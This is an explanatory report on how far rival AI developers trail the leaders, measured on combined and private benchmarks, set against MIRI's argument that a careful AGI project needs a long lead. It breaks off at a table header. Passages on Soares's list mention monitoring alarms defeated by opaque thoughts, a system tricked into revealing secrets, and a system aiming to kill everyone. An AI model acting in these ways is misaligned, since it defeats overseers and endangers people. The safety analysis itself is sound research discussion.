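# How far rivals trail the leading AI developers, and whether a safe project could hold a long enough lead

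## The claim that a safe AGI project needs a long lead

In AI development, a lead is the time between one developer reaching a level of capability and another reaching the same level. Companies and governments track leads because money and power are at stake. People who work on AI safety also want to know whether a careful developer could finish before a careless one. If building a very powerful AI system safely takes longer than building one carelessly, the careful developer can finish first only if its lead is longer than the extra time it needs.

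The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, developed this argument in 2017, mainly through its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, its executive director at the time. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several groups have measured how far rivals trail the leading AI developers, and most of their estimates are in months. MIRI's argument is about how long a lead safety requires, which these estimates don't measure.

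### The vocabulary

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Its glossary defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. MIRI's writers mean something more extreme by both terms. The AGI they worry about can improve itself or invent technologies far beyond present ones, and they expect that an unaligned AGI of that kind would kill everybody.

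The frontier is the set of the most capable AI models at a given date. The public frontier counts only released models, so it leaves out any that a lab is still using only internally. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what it does with an input. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, is available only through its developer's own service.

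A follower's lag can be measured in time or in points. The time gap is the number of months it takes to match a leader's score, and the score gap is the number of points between their best scores on the same date. Epoch AI, a research group, reports both for open-weight models. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number per model. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the leaders' best scores start to rise faster, a follower can stay 8 points behind while its lag in months gets shorter.

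Those four months are an observed gap, a lead measured from real models. The required margin is the lead that a careful project would need to finish its safety work before a careless rival catches up. Nobody has observed a required margin, which would require comparing the finishing dates of two AGI projects, one careful and one not.

### How much longer the careful project takes

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, stated the claim as a proposition that readers could vote on. He compared two projects with similar computing power and access to the same discoveries about how to make AI capable. The first builds an aligned AI, hurrying where it can but staying careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25 percent. This is a low bar, since a project with a 70 percent chance of failure would clear it. The second cuts every possible corner and builds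 an unaligned superintelligence. Yudkowsky proposed that, in the ordinary case, the careful project will need at least 50 percent more serial time (calendar time for steps that have to come one after another) than the corner-cutting one, or two years more, whichever is less.

Let *n* be the number of years that the corner-cutting project needs. The careful project then needs *n* + *e* years, where the extra time *e* obeys

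*e* ≥ min(0.5 × *n*, 2 years)

| Corner-cutting project needs (*n*) | Half of *n* | Minimum extra time (*e*) | Careful project needs at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 6 months | 1.5 years |
| 4 years | 2 years | 2 years | 6 years |
| 6 years | 3 years | 2 years | 8 years |

For projects of up to four years, the minimum lead is half of *n*. For longer projects it is two years, so a six-year project and a twenty-year project have the same minimum.

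Suppose a careful project reaches some stage *g* years before its rival, and from that stage the rival needs *n* years to finish while the careful project needs *n* + *e*. Counting from the day the careful project reached that stage, the rival finishes after *g* + *n* years, so the careful project finishes first only if *g* is greater than *e*. Its lead therefore only has to exceed the extra time it needs, provided that the rival doesn't speed up by using what the leader has already found out.

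"A years-long lead" therefore simplifies the claim. In a race already under way, *n* is the work that remains, and it keeps shrinking. The careful project needs a lead of at least two years when there are four years to go, six months when there is one year to go, and two months when there are four months to go. These minimums assume that the project has kept up with its safety work. A team that has put that work off until the last four months will have much more than two months of it left.

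Yudkowsky expected delay partly because he thought strict safety requirements usually lengthen ordinary engineering schedules by at least half. NASA has produced almost bug-free code for some projects at a hundred times the usual cost per line, and a space probe needs extraordinary checking before launch because nobody can repair it afterward. He also gave reasons specific to AI. Alignment adds parts to the system, such as tools for inspecting its reasoning or a separate AI that monitors it. Careful programmers have to do by hand some of the work that a reckless team would get done by letting the AGI rewrite itself. People have to approve the major steps, which is slow. When something strange happens, the careful team stops to find the cause instead of trying patches until the system seems to run. Yudkowsky thought a safe project would take longer even if alignment were easy in theory, because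 even an easy property takes extra time to get working on the first try in new software, under conditions that nobody can fully test in advance.

This is a good argument for expecting some delay, but a much weaker one for any particular figure. A hundredfold cost per line of code doesn't measure how much longer the work takes, and the overheads in surgery, rocketry and operating systems have little in common. The fifty percent figure is Yudkowsky's judgement of a safe minimum.

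The most promising argument against even the minimum is that alignment isn't extra work. An anonymous participant argued roughly this in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a transcript of an online chat from September 2021. The participant said that a system people find useful on complex problems will already need deep corrections or a sound design from the start. If so, the corner-cutting project has to do much of the same work, and *e* shrinks towards zero. Yudkowsky expected developers' corrections to weak systems to fail in much stronger ones. On his view, a product can be useful and sell well while the alignment work needed for stronger systems is still undone. Neither could point to a test that would settle the disagreement, because it concerned systems stronger than any that existed.

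### What MIRI wanted the lead for

The argument reappeared in December 2017 as part of the "strategic background" to a fundraising appeal. MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. Humanity would first need a stable period in which to work out what it wants. Before that, somebody would have to end the period in which AGI might destroy the world at any time, most likely with a technology that a project develops with the help of an early AGI. This AGI would carry out a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks, and it should have no more capability than those tasks need, because every added capability makes alignment harder.

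MIRI then said that a project able to do this would need good operational secrecy, closure (research results, code and weights stay inside the project), trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good, a security mindset, sufficient resources and a heavy priority on alignment. It would also need a lead large enough "to spend a substantial amount of time on safety measures", though MIRI gave no number here. MIRI said it knew of no project that met all the conditions.

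Rob Bensinger of MIRI later wrote in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* that some readers had taken the chain of steps for MIRI's own plan to build an AGI, when it described how events would most plausibly go if they turned out well. (MIRI has since given up on this route and calls for an international halt.) Others had read "minimal aligned AGI" as permission to do the minimum of alignment work, which is close to the opposite of what MIRI meant. Bensinger also explained that "trustworthy command" means that everyone in the chain of command understands how hard and dangerous alignment is, and that managers without technical training will not object if the technical leaders delete the code or abort the project. The lead matters here because a team that deletes its code has to start part of the work again, and will only delete it if there are months to spare.

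The strategic background gives only one duration. MIRI did not expect developers to be able to align most kinds of AGI after the fact without "long, multi-year delays". Yudkowsky's minimum can shrink to two months, but it has a different starting point. It covers any attainable careful path, including one where the team chose a design years earlier because it would be easy to understand. MIRI's multi-year delays apply to a team that picks its design for power and turns to alignment afterwards. So the required lead depends heavily on choices that a developer makes long before the end of the race, and being a few months ahead can't make up for a bad choice.

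MIRI promised to say more about its criteria for an adequate project, but the fuller account did not appear until 30 May 2022, when Yudkowsky (2022) released a lightly edited draft from 2017 as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. In a comment on it, Bensinger reported that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their own past alignment research had failed, and that results were arriving too slowly for the time they thought was left. On that assessment, a safe project would need a longer lead than it did in 2017, and perhaps no lead would be long enough.

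### Where the months would go

Soares's *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, written in July 2017, describes an imaginary group called DeepAI that has built a system very good at general learning and reasoning. If DeepAI did not care about the consequences, it could have the system improving itself within a year. Soares listed seventeen discoveries that could delay the group by making it redesign, recode or retrain large parts of what it had.

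In one entry, the team wants an alarm that goes off when the system thinks a certain kind of thought, but finds that the thoughts are too opaque for any program to classify, or that they arise from scattered parts of the system that nobody designed for monitoring. In another, the team forbids the system to reason about deceiving people, and the ban destroys its ability to ask the programmers clarifying questions. In a third, the plan puts the system in contact with hostile outsiders, who manage to trick it into revealing its secrets, and hardening it takes many months. In each case Soares assumed that the team notices the problem. The time is spent fixing the underlying cause, because removing only the symptoms would silence the alarms and leave the system dangerous.

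DeepAI is about a year from the end, so Yudkowsky's rule gives it a minimum of six months. According to the preface to the published list, the world needs a group that can hope to reach AGI with "more than a year of lead time", counting ideas and methods it has kept private, and that is closed enough not to lose that lead at once. Attempts to align systems as opaque as the current best ones will very likely fail, according to the same preface.

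Soares became uneasy about the list. He called it narrow, the first things that came to one person's mind on one day, and worried that readers would think its seventeen entries covered the whole problem. He expected the team to run into trouble earlier, when it glimpses the system's thoughts, sees that the system is trying to kill everyone, and has no idea how to change that. A year's lead would not help a team in that position, because the whole case for a lead assumes that the team knows what to do with the time. MIRI's later writings are much more pessimistic on that point than the list is.

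People still make the basic claim, usually without numbers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a 2026 paper, says that AGI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety. It also describes an effect that MIRI's formula leaves out. A race shortens the time available for alignment work and draws effort away from it, and the fear of losing can also push responsible developers to cut corners. A careful project may therefore stop being careful well before anyone overtakes it.

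### How soon others follow

In the 2021 *Discussion*, Yudkowsky gave his view of how much time a leader would have. He said that even a handful of coordinated projects could do nothing to stop somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone "3 months or 2 years later". In the scenario he sketched, DeepMind builds AGI first. If nobody steals the code, another lab follows in about a year, and if that lab is Anthropic, it might hold back too. After two years, the technology starts to reach Facebook's AI laboratory, hobbyists at home, and intelligence agencies that steal copies from one another.

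Yudkowsky thought the first developer to build AGI would have a lead of only about three months if developers kept publishing their work until the last months, when AGI was plainly near. By then, everyone else would already have almost all the ingredients. A developer that managed to keep the technology from spreading might have two years, but he thought success would take a miracle even then.

In 2022 Yudkowsky expected that two years after the leading actor became able to destroy the world, five other actors would be able to as well. An agreement among the strongest developers to hold back would only postpone the deadline for a safe project, because improving chips and algorithms bring AGI within reach of weaker actors with ever smaller shares of the world's computing power. Removing the deadline would require a complete halt to progress in both chips and algorithms.

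Measured gaps between AI developers bear directly on these forecasts because both concern how long rivals take to match the leader. One can take a model that stood alone at the frontier and count the developers that have matched it two years later. If leaders regularly stayed three years ahead of everyone, Yudkowsky would have been wrong about how fast capability spreads, but if followers regularly catch up within months, the record fits what he said. However, he was talking about AGI, and the measurements concern weaker systems. By the time developers are close to AGI, secrecy could be tighter, or AI could speed up the leader's own research and extend its lead.

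The same measurements don't show how much extra time alignment takes. Testing that would require two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power that differ only in how careful they are, and no pair of real laboratories comes close. If one lab is five months ahead of another, those five months reflect talent, money, chips and luck, along with whatever time either lab spent on safety. A measured gap of four months is therefore evidence about whether any developer has a year's lead, but it is no evidence that MIRI was wrong to ask for more than a year.

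### The lab, the country and the download

A developer has a different lead over each of its rivals, and the differences matter for more than the arithmetic.

The closest rival is typically another closed lab with comparable money and chips. It could finish an AGI by itself, so if it cuts corners, the careful project has only as much time as that lab is behind. But it may not cut corners, and Yudkowsky thought that at least some of the leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world. He said his pessimism was about what happens once the technology has spread further. A one-month lead could be enough if the rival would agree to stop, but would help very little otherwise.

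No agreement among American companies, and no American law, can hold back the best Chinese lab. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a 2026 study of rules for pacing a frontier lab, cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If a government pauses its own labs for longer than that lead, the other country takes over the frontier. The study also points out that the regulator has to commit itself before it knows how productive safety research will be. In this report's terms, the regulator has an estimate of the observed gap but must decide how much of it to use without knowing the required margin.

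The rivals also include anyone who has downloaded a model. Nobody can negotiate with these people, because nobody knows who they are. Bengio and colleagues explain that a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, and that users can remove the safeguards far more easily than they could with a closed model. Most of the people who download a model do not have the chips to train a stronger one, so a small gap between open and closed models does not by itself turn them into AGI projects. A small gap would matter most in the case Yudkowsky described in 2021, where the released system needs only more computing power to become lethal.

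The Chinese lab and the downloader are also linked, because Chinese companies have become particularly important publishers of open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and that it matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Once a company like Z.ai publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware to run the model is no further behind the frontier than the company is.

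## Gaps measured on combined benchmark scores

To measure a lead in months, a researcher needs every model's release date and its score on one common scale. The researcher finds when the leaders were last at the follower's score and counts the months since. Release dates are public, but a common scale is harder to get. Within a few years, and sometimes within months, the best models answer nearly every question on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) correctly, so it no longer separates them. On a newer and harder benchmark, the older models all score close to zero. Often nobody has run the two models being compared on the same test.

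### Putting every model on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by stitching benchmarks together, and their approach became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. Every model gets a capability *C*. Every benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and a model's expected score on a benchmark is

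expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a* × (*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope sets how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, a model whose capability rises from 140 to 150 should improve its score from 25 to 72 percent. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, the same model should improve only from 39 to 59 percent.

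A program then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that share no benchmark can be compared through other models tested on the benchmarks of both. The formula does not determine the scale's zero point or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. A point therefore means only one twentieth of the distance between those two models. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index draws on 41 benchmarks. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the ranking, funded the original paper, but Epoch AI has full rights over the index.

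The calculation doesn't use release dates, so the steady rise of the best scores over time isn't built into the method. Epoch AI estimates that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. For non-reasoning models, the pace was 6 points a year. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the pace increased in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. A developer 8 points behind would need 16 months to reach the leader's current score at 6 points a year, but about 7 months at 14.

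The weakest assumption is that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues say that it can't, and made the assumption for simplicity. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, but several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A lag on the ECI is therefore a lag in a sort of average ability, and the lag in a particular field can be quite different. For example, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag in cybersecurity, measured on a separate index.

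### From scores to months

*The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) credits the study behind the four-month figure to Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards. The study covers 1 January to 28 May 2026, and Epoch AI describes the procedure as follows:

1. Pick a day, and find the open-weight model with the highest ECI score up to then.
2. Go back through the record of the best model on each earlier date, and find the most recent date on which the leader was not significantly better than this open-weight model.
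3. Count the days since that date.
4. Do the same for every day in the period, and average the results.

The researchers use a method called a bootstrap to judge whether an old leader is significantly better than an open-weight model. Every ECI score is an estimate that would have come out a little differently with other test results. To measure this variation, they draw a random sample from their collection of benchmark scores, putting each score back after drawing it, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. They recompute the whole index from this sample, and repeat the process many times. They compare the two models within the same recomputed index, so a quirk of the sample that lifts both doesn't look like a difference between them. If the open-weight model beats the old leader in at least 5 percent of the samples, the leader is considered not significantly better, and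 the open-weight model counts as having caught up.

The average gap of four months comes from a rule that favors the follower, because an open-weight model can lose the comparison in 19 samples out of 20 and still count as level. The 90 percent interval for the 8-point score gap runs from 7 to 11. Epoch AI thinks the true gap may be larger, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading labs do not release all their best models.

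### One data set, three answers

The measured gap depends heavily on the rule used, as the scores on 1 May 2026 illustrate. The best open-weight model that day was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 151.6 in the data that Epoch AI published with the study. The best closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 159.35, a gap of 7.75 points. The leading models had scored about 150 until 17 November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro raised the top score to 153.45. GPT-5.2 Pro followed on 11 December at 154.19, and GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026 at 155.89.

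| How to count | Last day the leader was no better | Gap on 1 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6's best estimate must be at least as high | 17 November 2025 | 165 days (5.4 months) |
| Kimi K2.6 ties with Gemini 3 Pro | 10 December 2025 | 142 days (4.7 months) |
| Kimi K2.6 also ties with GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 February 2026 | 86 days (2.8 months) |
| Divide 7.75 points by 14 points a year | (not needed) | 6.6 months |

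Determining which of these ties hold requires the bootstrap samples. But GPT-5.2 Pro scores less than one point above Gemini 3 Pro, and that day's gap changes by eight weeks depending on whether Kimi K2.6 ties with GPT-5.2 Pro.

The averages for the whole period vary in the same way. They are four months under the tie rule and six months if the open-weight model's best estimate must exceed the leader's. Dividing 8 points by 14 points a year gives about seven months.

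These figures measure different things. On the best estimate, the leaders had been above the followers' level for about six months, but their lead exceeded the noise in the scores for only four of those months. The seven-month figure is how long the leaders would have taken to gain the last 8 points at their average rate since September 2024. They actually gained them a little faster. This figure also depends on the estimated score gap, and an interval of 7 to 11 points gives a range of six to nine months.

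Dividing the score gap by the pace of progress doesn't always give the longest estimate of the lag. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the gap on the ECI was down to 5 points by 1 September 2026. At 14 points a year, that is a little over four months. Counting days on the scores that Epoch AI used that month gives almost six months, because the best open-weight model by then, Kimi K3, scored 157.3, a level GPT-5.4 Pro had passed on 5 March. The two estimates differ because the top score had hardly risen since April. GPT-5.5 Pro had reached 161.7 on the updated scores, Claude Fable 5 added less than a point in June, and no model released in July or the first half of August beat it. During such a lull, followers can close the score gap even as the time since the leaders were at the followers' level keeps growing.

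Mozilla also estimated the lag using data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks, in hours of human work, that models can complete half the time. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, and their task length doubled every 5.5 months, which implies a lag of about 4.4 months. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score predicts its task length well, so this estimate supports the ECI figure less than an independent measure would.

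The scores also change when new test results come in. GPT-5.5 Pro went from 159.35 in the data for the May study to 161.71 in September, while Kimi K2.6 fell from 151.6 to 151.0. The gap between them grew from under 8 points to almost 11, although neither model had changed. At the frontier's average rate of progress, those 3 extra points correspond to two and a half months.

Six months is a better single estimate of the gap in early 2026 than four, because the tie rule can shift the date only in the follower's favour, and does so most for models with uncertain scores. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, is an extreme case. Its best estimate in Epoch AI's data is 143.8, a level the leaders had passed almost six months earlier, but its 90 percent interval runs up to 157.8, far above the score of GPT-5, the best model at the time. The open-weight study excludes Qwen3-Max because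 it is closed, but an open-weight model with the same estimate and interval would have counted as level with the frontier on release.

### Why the US-China gap looks longer

Epoch AI has published three studies of this kind, and their headline figures are three, four and seven months.

| Study | Follower | Period | Average lag | When the follower counts as level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | No significant difference in scores |
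| Epoch AI, US and China | Chinese models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Scores within one ECI point |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Open-weight models | 1 January to 28 May 2026 | 4 months | Better in at least 5 percent of samples |

The October 2025 study averaged over levels of capability instead of days, measuring how much later the best open models reached each ECI value than the best closed ones. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3, and the average score gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. Individual cases varied widely. The Chinese company DeepSeek took about 14 months to match GPT-4, and its DeepSeek-V2 counted as a match only under the tie rule, since it scored 125 to GPT-4's 126. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rated on par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and open models did not fall behind again until OpenAI released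 o1-mini in September 2024.

In June 2026 Epoch AI described the change from three months to four as a slight widening. The evidence for that is thin, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and an average over days can differ from an average over levels even on the same data.

The seven-month gap for China is harder to reconcile with the other two results. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States, and that the US-China gap closely resembled the one between closed and open-weight models. This makes sense because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. But although the studies largely measure the same models, one average is twice as long as the other.

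The tie rule probably accounts for much of the difference. The US-China study counts a Chinese model as level with an American one only if it scores no more than one point lower. The open-weight studies allow a difference of several points because the scores are so uncertain. In the 2026 data, for example, the interval around Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148 to 159. A one-point allowance is much closer to the strict rule, which gave a gap of six months for open-weight models in 2026. Llama also contributes to the difference between the averages because it is American. It could close the open-weight gap in the summer of 2024, but not China's.

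The seven-month figure and the later four-month figure therefore don't show that Chinese labs made progress, and subtracting one from the other would be a mistake. A proper comparison would apply the same rule to both groups over the same months.

### Lags on the Artificial Analysis indexes

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes two indexes. Its Intelligence Index is meant for comparing new releases, and its tests change from version to version. Its Progress Index puts models from different years on a common scale. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) chose the Progress Index for that reason in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, and his figures are the most recent.

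Raschka counts the days between a released closed model first matching or beating an open-weight model's score and the open-weight model's release. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on that date. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, at 368 points, compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 323 for Ergo.

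The increase from 64 to 93 days comes from how the lag is measured. The open-weight lag grows by one day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. A model that is two months behind at release and stays the best open-weight model for three months ends up five months behind, with an average lag of three and a half months. Lags measured at release, as in many charts, are therefore lower than lags averaged over days using the same rule.

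When a follower exactly matches a former leader's score, Raschka measures the lag from the day the leader's model came out, while Epoch AI measures it from the day another model overtook the leader's. If the leader's model had stayed in the lead for four months, Raschka's lag would be four months longer than Epoch AI's for the same scores.

The choice of index can matter as much. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind at its release on 20 January 2025, counting from OpenAI's release of o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024. On the ECI, R1 scores about three points above o1-mini and four above o1-preview, and the first closed model to match it was the full o1, released only 34 days before R1. The same rule therefore puts R1 either one month or more than four months behind, depending on whether the index places it just above or just below a single model.

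An older chart in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag of open-weight models on the Intelligence Index. It covers the 23 models, from a total of 324, that were the best open-weight models when they came out. On 17 June 2026 the newest of them, GLM-5.2, matched GPT-5.4 and was 3.4 months behind. The lag was smallest at 2.2 months and largest at 9.8, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, so the chart seems to show that open models have closed most of that gap.

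Part of that story is probably an artefact. The 9.8-month figure depends on DeepSeek V3 being no better than Claude 3 Opus, but on the ECI it scores more than six points higher and is about three and a half months behind the frontier. This version of the Intelligence Index uses tests that are hard for 2026 models, so older models bunch together near the bottom. yaroslavvb warns that the ranking there is noisy for 2023 models, and removed Solar Mini by hand because it ranked above stronger contemporaries. The research firm SemiAnalysis avoids the problem by judging Llama 2 on four benchmarks that were current in 2023, although this makes it harder to put different years on one chart.

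### Points and votes

The score gap on the Intelligence Index has varied far more than the time lag, which was about three months in both June and December 2026. In June, the best open-weight model scored 51, 9 points behind Claude Fable 5 at 60. By 1 September the gap was 3 points, according to Mozilla. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, the programmer Simon Willison reported that it scored 55, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. In early December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the same model 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models.

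New closed models such as Claude Fable 5.2 explain some of the last jump, but the scale has also changed, which would explain why Claude Fable 5 scored 60 in June and its successor, Fable 5.1, scored only 53 in Willison's comparison. Scores from different versions of the index shouldn't be combined in one series, and a gap in points can't be converted into months without the leaders' past scores on the same version.

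Arena ratings are even less useful for measuring a lead in time. On the Arena website, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. A model with a lead of *d* points should win a share of the votes equal to 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a lead of 50 points means winning about 57 percent. The lead measures how often people prefer one model's answers, which is useful to a company choosing a chatbot, but not how long the other developer will need to catch up. That could be weeks if the leaders are improving fast, or years if they have stalled.

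The investor Tomasz Tunguz says that closed models led the Arena by an enormous margin in 2023, were roughly level with open models for nearly a year after DeepSeek-R1 appeared, and then pulled away again with GPT-5.2 and Claude Fable 5. The ECI shows no such tie in 2025. GPT-5 scored 150 when it came out that August, more than five points above the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's table. Both accounts can be right. Either model can answer many of the questions people ask a chatbot well, and in those cases people vote on style or length, whereas the benchmarks in the ECI include problems that only the stronger model can solve.

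### What the months refer to

Combined scores are good for tracking the gap over a long time. Epoch AI can apply one rule to hundreds of models from early 2023 onwards, so a lasting doubling of the lag would show up, whatever one thinks of the rule. People who use this method can disagree about whether open-weight models were four or seven months behind in early 2026, but none of them finds a gap of two years. Even the slowest catch-up in Epoch AI's studies, to GPT-4, took 14 months.

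This lead doesn't belong to any one company, though. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all held the top place on these charts, and each new release adds to the distance from the open-weight models. A single lab's lead over its closest rival is much smaller. Ho and colleagues estimated that in late 2025 the ten best models, which included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other on their original scale, which has larger units than the ECI. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on that scale, so the first model was a bit over four months ahead of the tenth.

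All these lags also measure how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now. MIRI's argument is about how long the followers will take to reach the leader's current level, and the two are equal only if the followers match the leaders' pace. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached 337 points on the Progress Index about two months after Claude Fable 5.1 did. As of 3 December 2026, no open-weight model had reached the 368 points of Claude Fable 5.2, so the length of that lead was still unknown.

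## Gaps measured on private tests and by government evaluators

A developer can raise its model's score on a public benchmark by training on the questions or close imitations of them, and the score then overstates how well the model handles tasks it wasn't trained on. If followers do this more than leaders, public tests understate the gap between them. In August 2026, Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests SemiAnalysis had picked, but the firm's analysts kept using Fable 5 for their daily work. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's better product and partly to how easily developers can train for public tests.

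A private benchmark's questions are unpublished, which makes it harder to train a model specifically to do well on them. Independent researchers and US government testers have both used private benchmarks to measure the lag and found that open-weight models do worse on them.

### A clock for every threshold

A 2026 study of 17 benchmarks measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, separately on 8 private tests and 9 public ones. On each benchmark, the researchers set a series of score thresholds, usually one every 5 percent, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. This method doesn't require putting the benchmarks on a common scale. DeepSeek-R1, for example, crossed several thresholds 4.3 months after o1-preview, and each counts as a 4.3-month gap. The study has about 110 such data points.

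The method assumes that somebody has tested every important model on every benchmark, which is rarely true. The researchers therefore excluded a threshold if a model missing from the data would probably have crossed it first. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and the researchers overruled it in several cases, always to keep a data point it had rejected.

The researchers date each gap by the release of the open-weight model, so the 4.3 months count as the lag in January 2025, not in September 2024, when the closed model came out. Open-weight models have not yet matched many of the newest closed models. If the researchers dated gaps by the closed model's release, the recent figures would include only the quick catch-ups, and the lag would seem to shrink even if it hadn't.

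This choice means that a single release can produce lags of very different lengths. Suppose DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, had an official score of 40 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles. It would be about 5 months behind the closed models that first reached the higher thresholds, and 8 or 9 months behind Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro at the lower ones. All of these lags could enter the study. Epoch AI's rule uses only the highest level that the follower has reached, so it would give 5 months. The study's threshold method therefore tends to give longer lags than Epoch AI's rule when open-weight models improve in rare, large steps.

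The study found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. On both sets, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since. The researchers take this as a hint that the trend is real, because the two sets share no benchmarks. Excluding non-Chinese open-weight models makes the gap notably larger before the release of Llama 3.1 in July 2024, but changes it little after that.

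Several of the study's known biases push the private figure up:

- **Hosting.** People who run a private test don't want to hand its questions to the developer, so they often run Chinese models through other companies that promise to keep no data. Some of these companies serve a subtly degraded version of the model, and a tester can easily miss the fault.
- **Lucky first crossings.** The first model over a threshold has often had a good day. Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open ones, so the closed side gets more chances at a lucky early crossing.
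- **Leaks.** Some private benchmarks are only partly private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, and the ARC tests have passed through developers' services. If this raised closed models' scores, they crossed the thresholds too early.

Nobody has quantified any of these. The underlying scores also vary in quality. Only six of the 17 benchmarks, three private and three public, had a single independent tester run every model in a comparable way, and some of the scores from 2023 and 2024 came from the developers themselves.

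The difference between 8–10 and 4–6 months may also reflect subject matter rather than secrecy, because the private tests cover different subjects from the public ones. The gap is clearly larger in the study's "reasoning" category than in the others, but all three reasoning benchmarks are private, so the researchers can't tell whether open-weight models are weak at reasoning or weak on questions they haven't seen.

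In an Epoch AI test that developers had little reason to train for, Aiden Ament and Greg Burnham used 60 photos from three IKEA furniture builds to measure how well models reason about assembly. The best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in 10 months, and Epoch AI reports that open-weight models trailed by about seven months. That lag is longer than the four months it found on its general index, which fits the idea that followers do worse on unfamiliar work. But this is one narrow test, and weakness at interpreting images would produce the same lag.

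The gap measured on private tests is still the better guide to how soon a rival could build an AGI, because that work would consist largely of problems nobody has solved before, and no developer can practise on the answers.

### The American government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, has a mandate to evaluate the leading Chinese models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. In DeepSeek's own results, the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI (2026) found it about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

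CAISI's calculation resembles the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but it uses individual questions instead of whole benchmarks and assumes that the odds of success rise with a model's score at the same rate on every question. An extra 400 points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro gives it about 14 times the odds, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

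CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. It tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 two months later on a slightly different set. The scores below are percentages from the two evaluations.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
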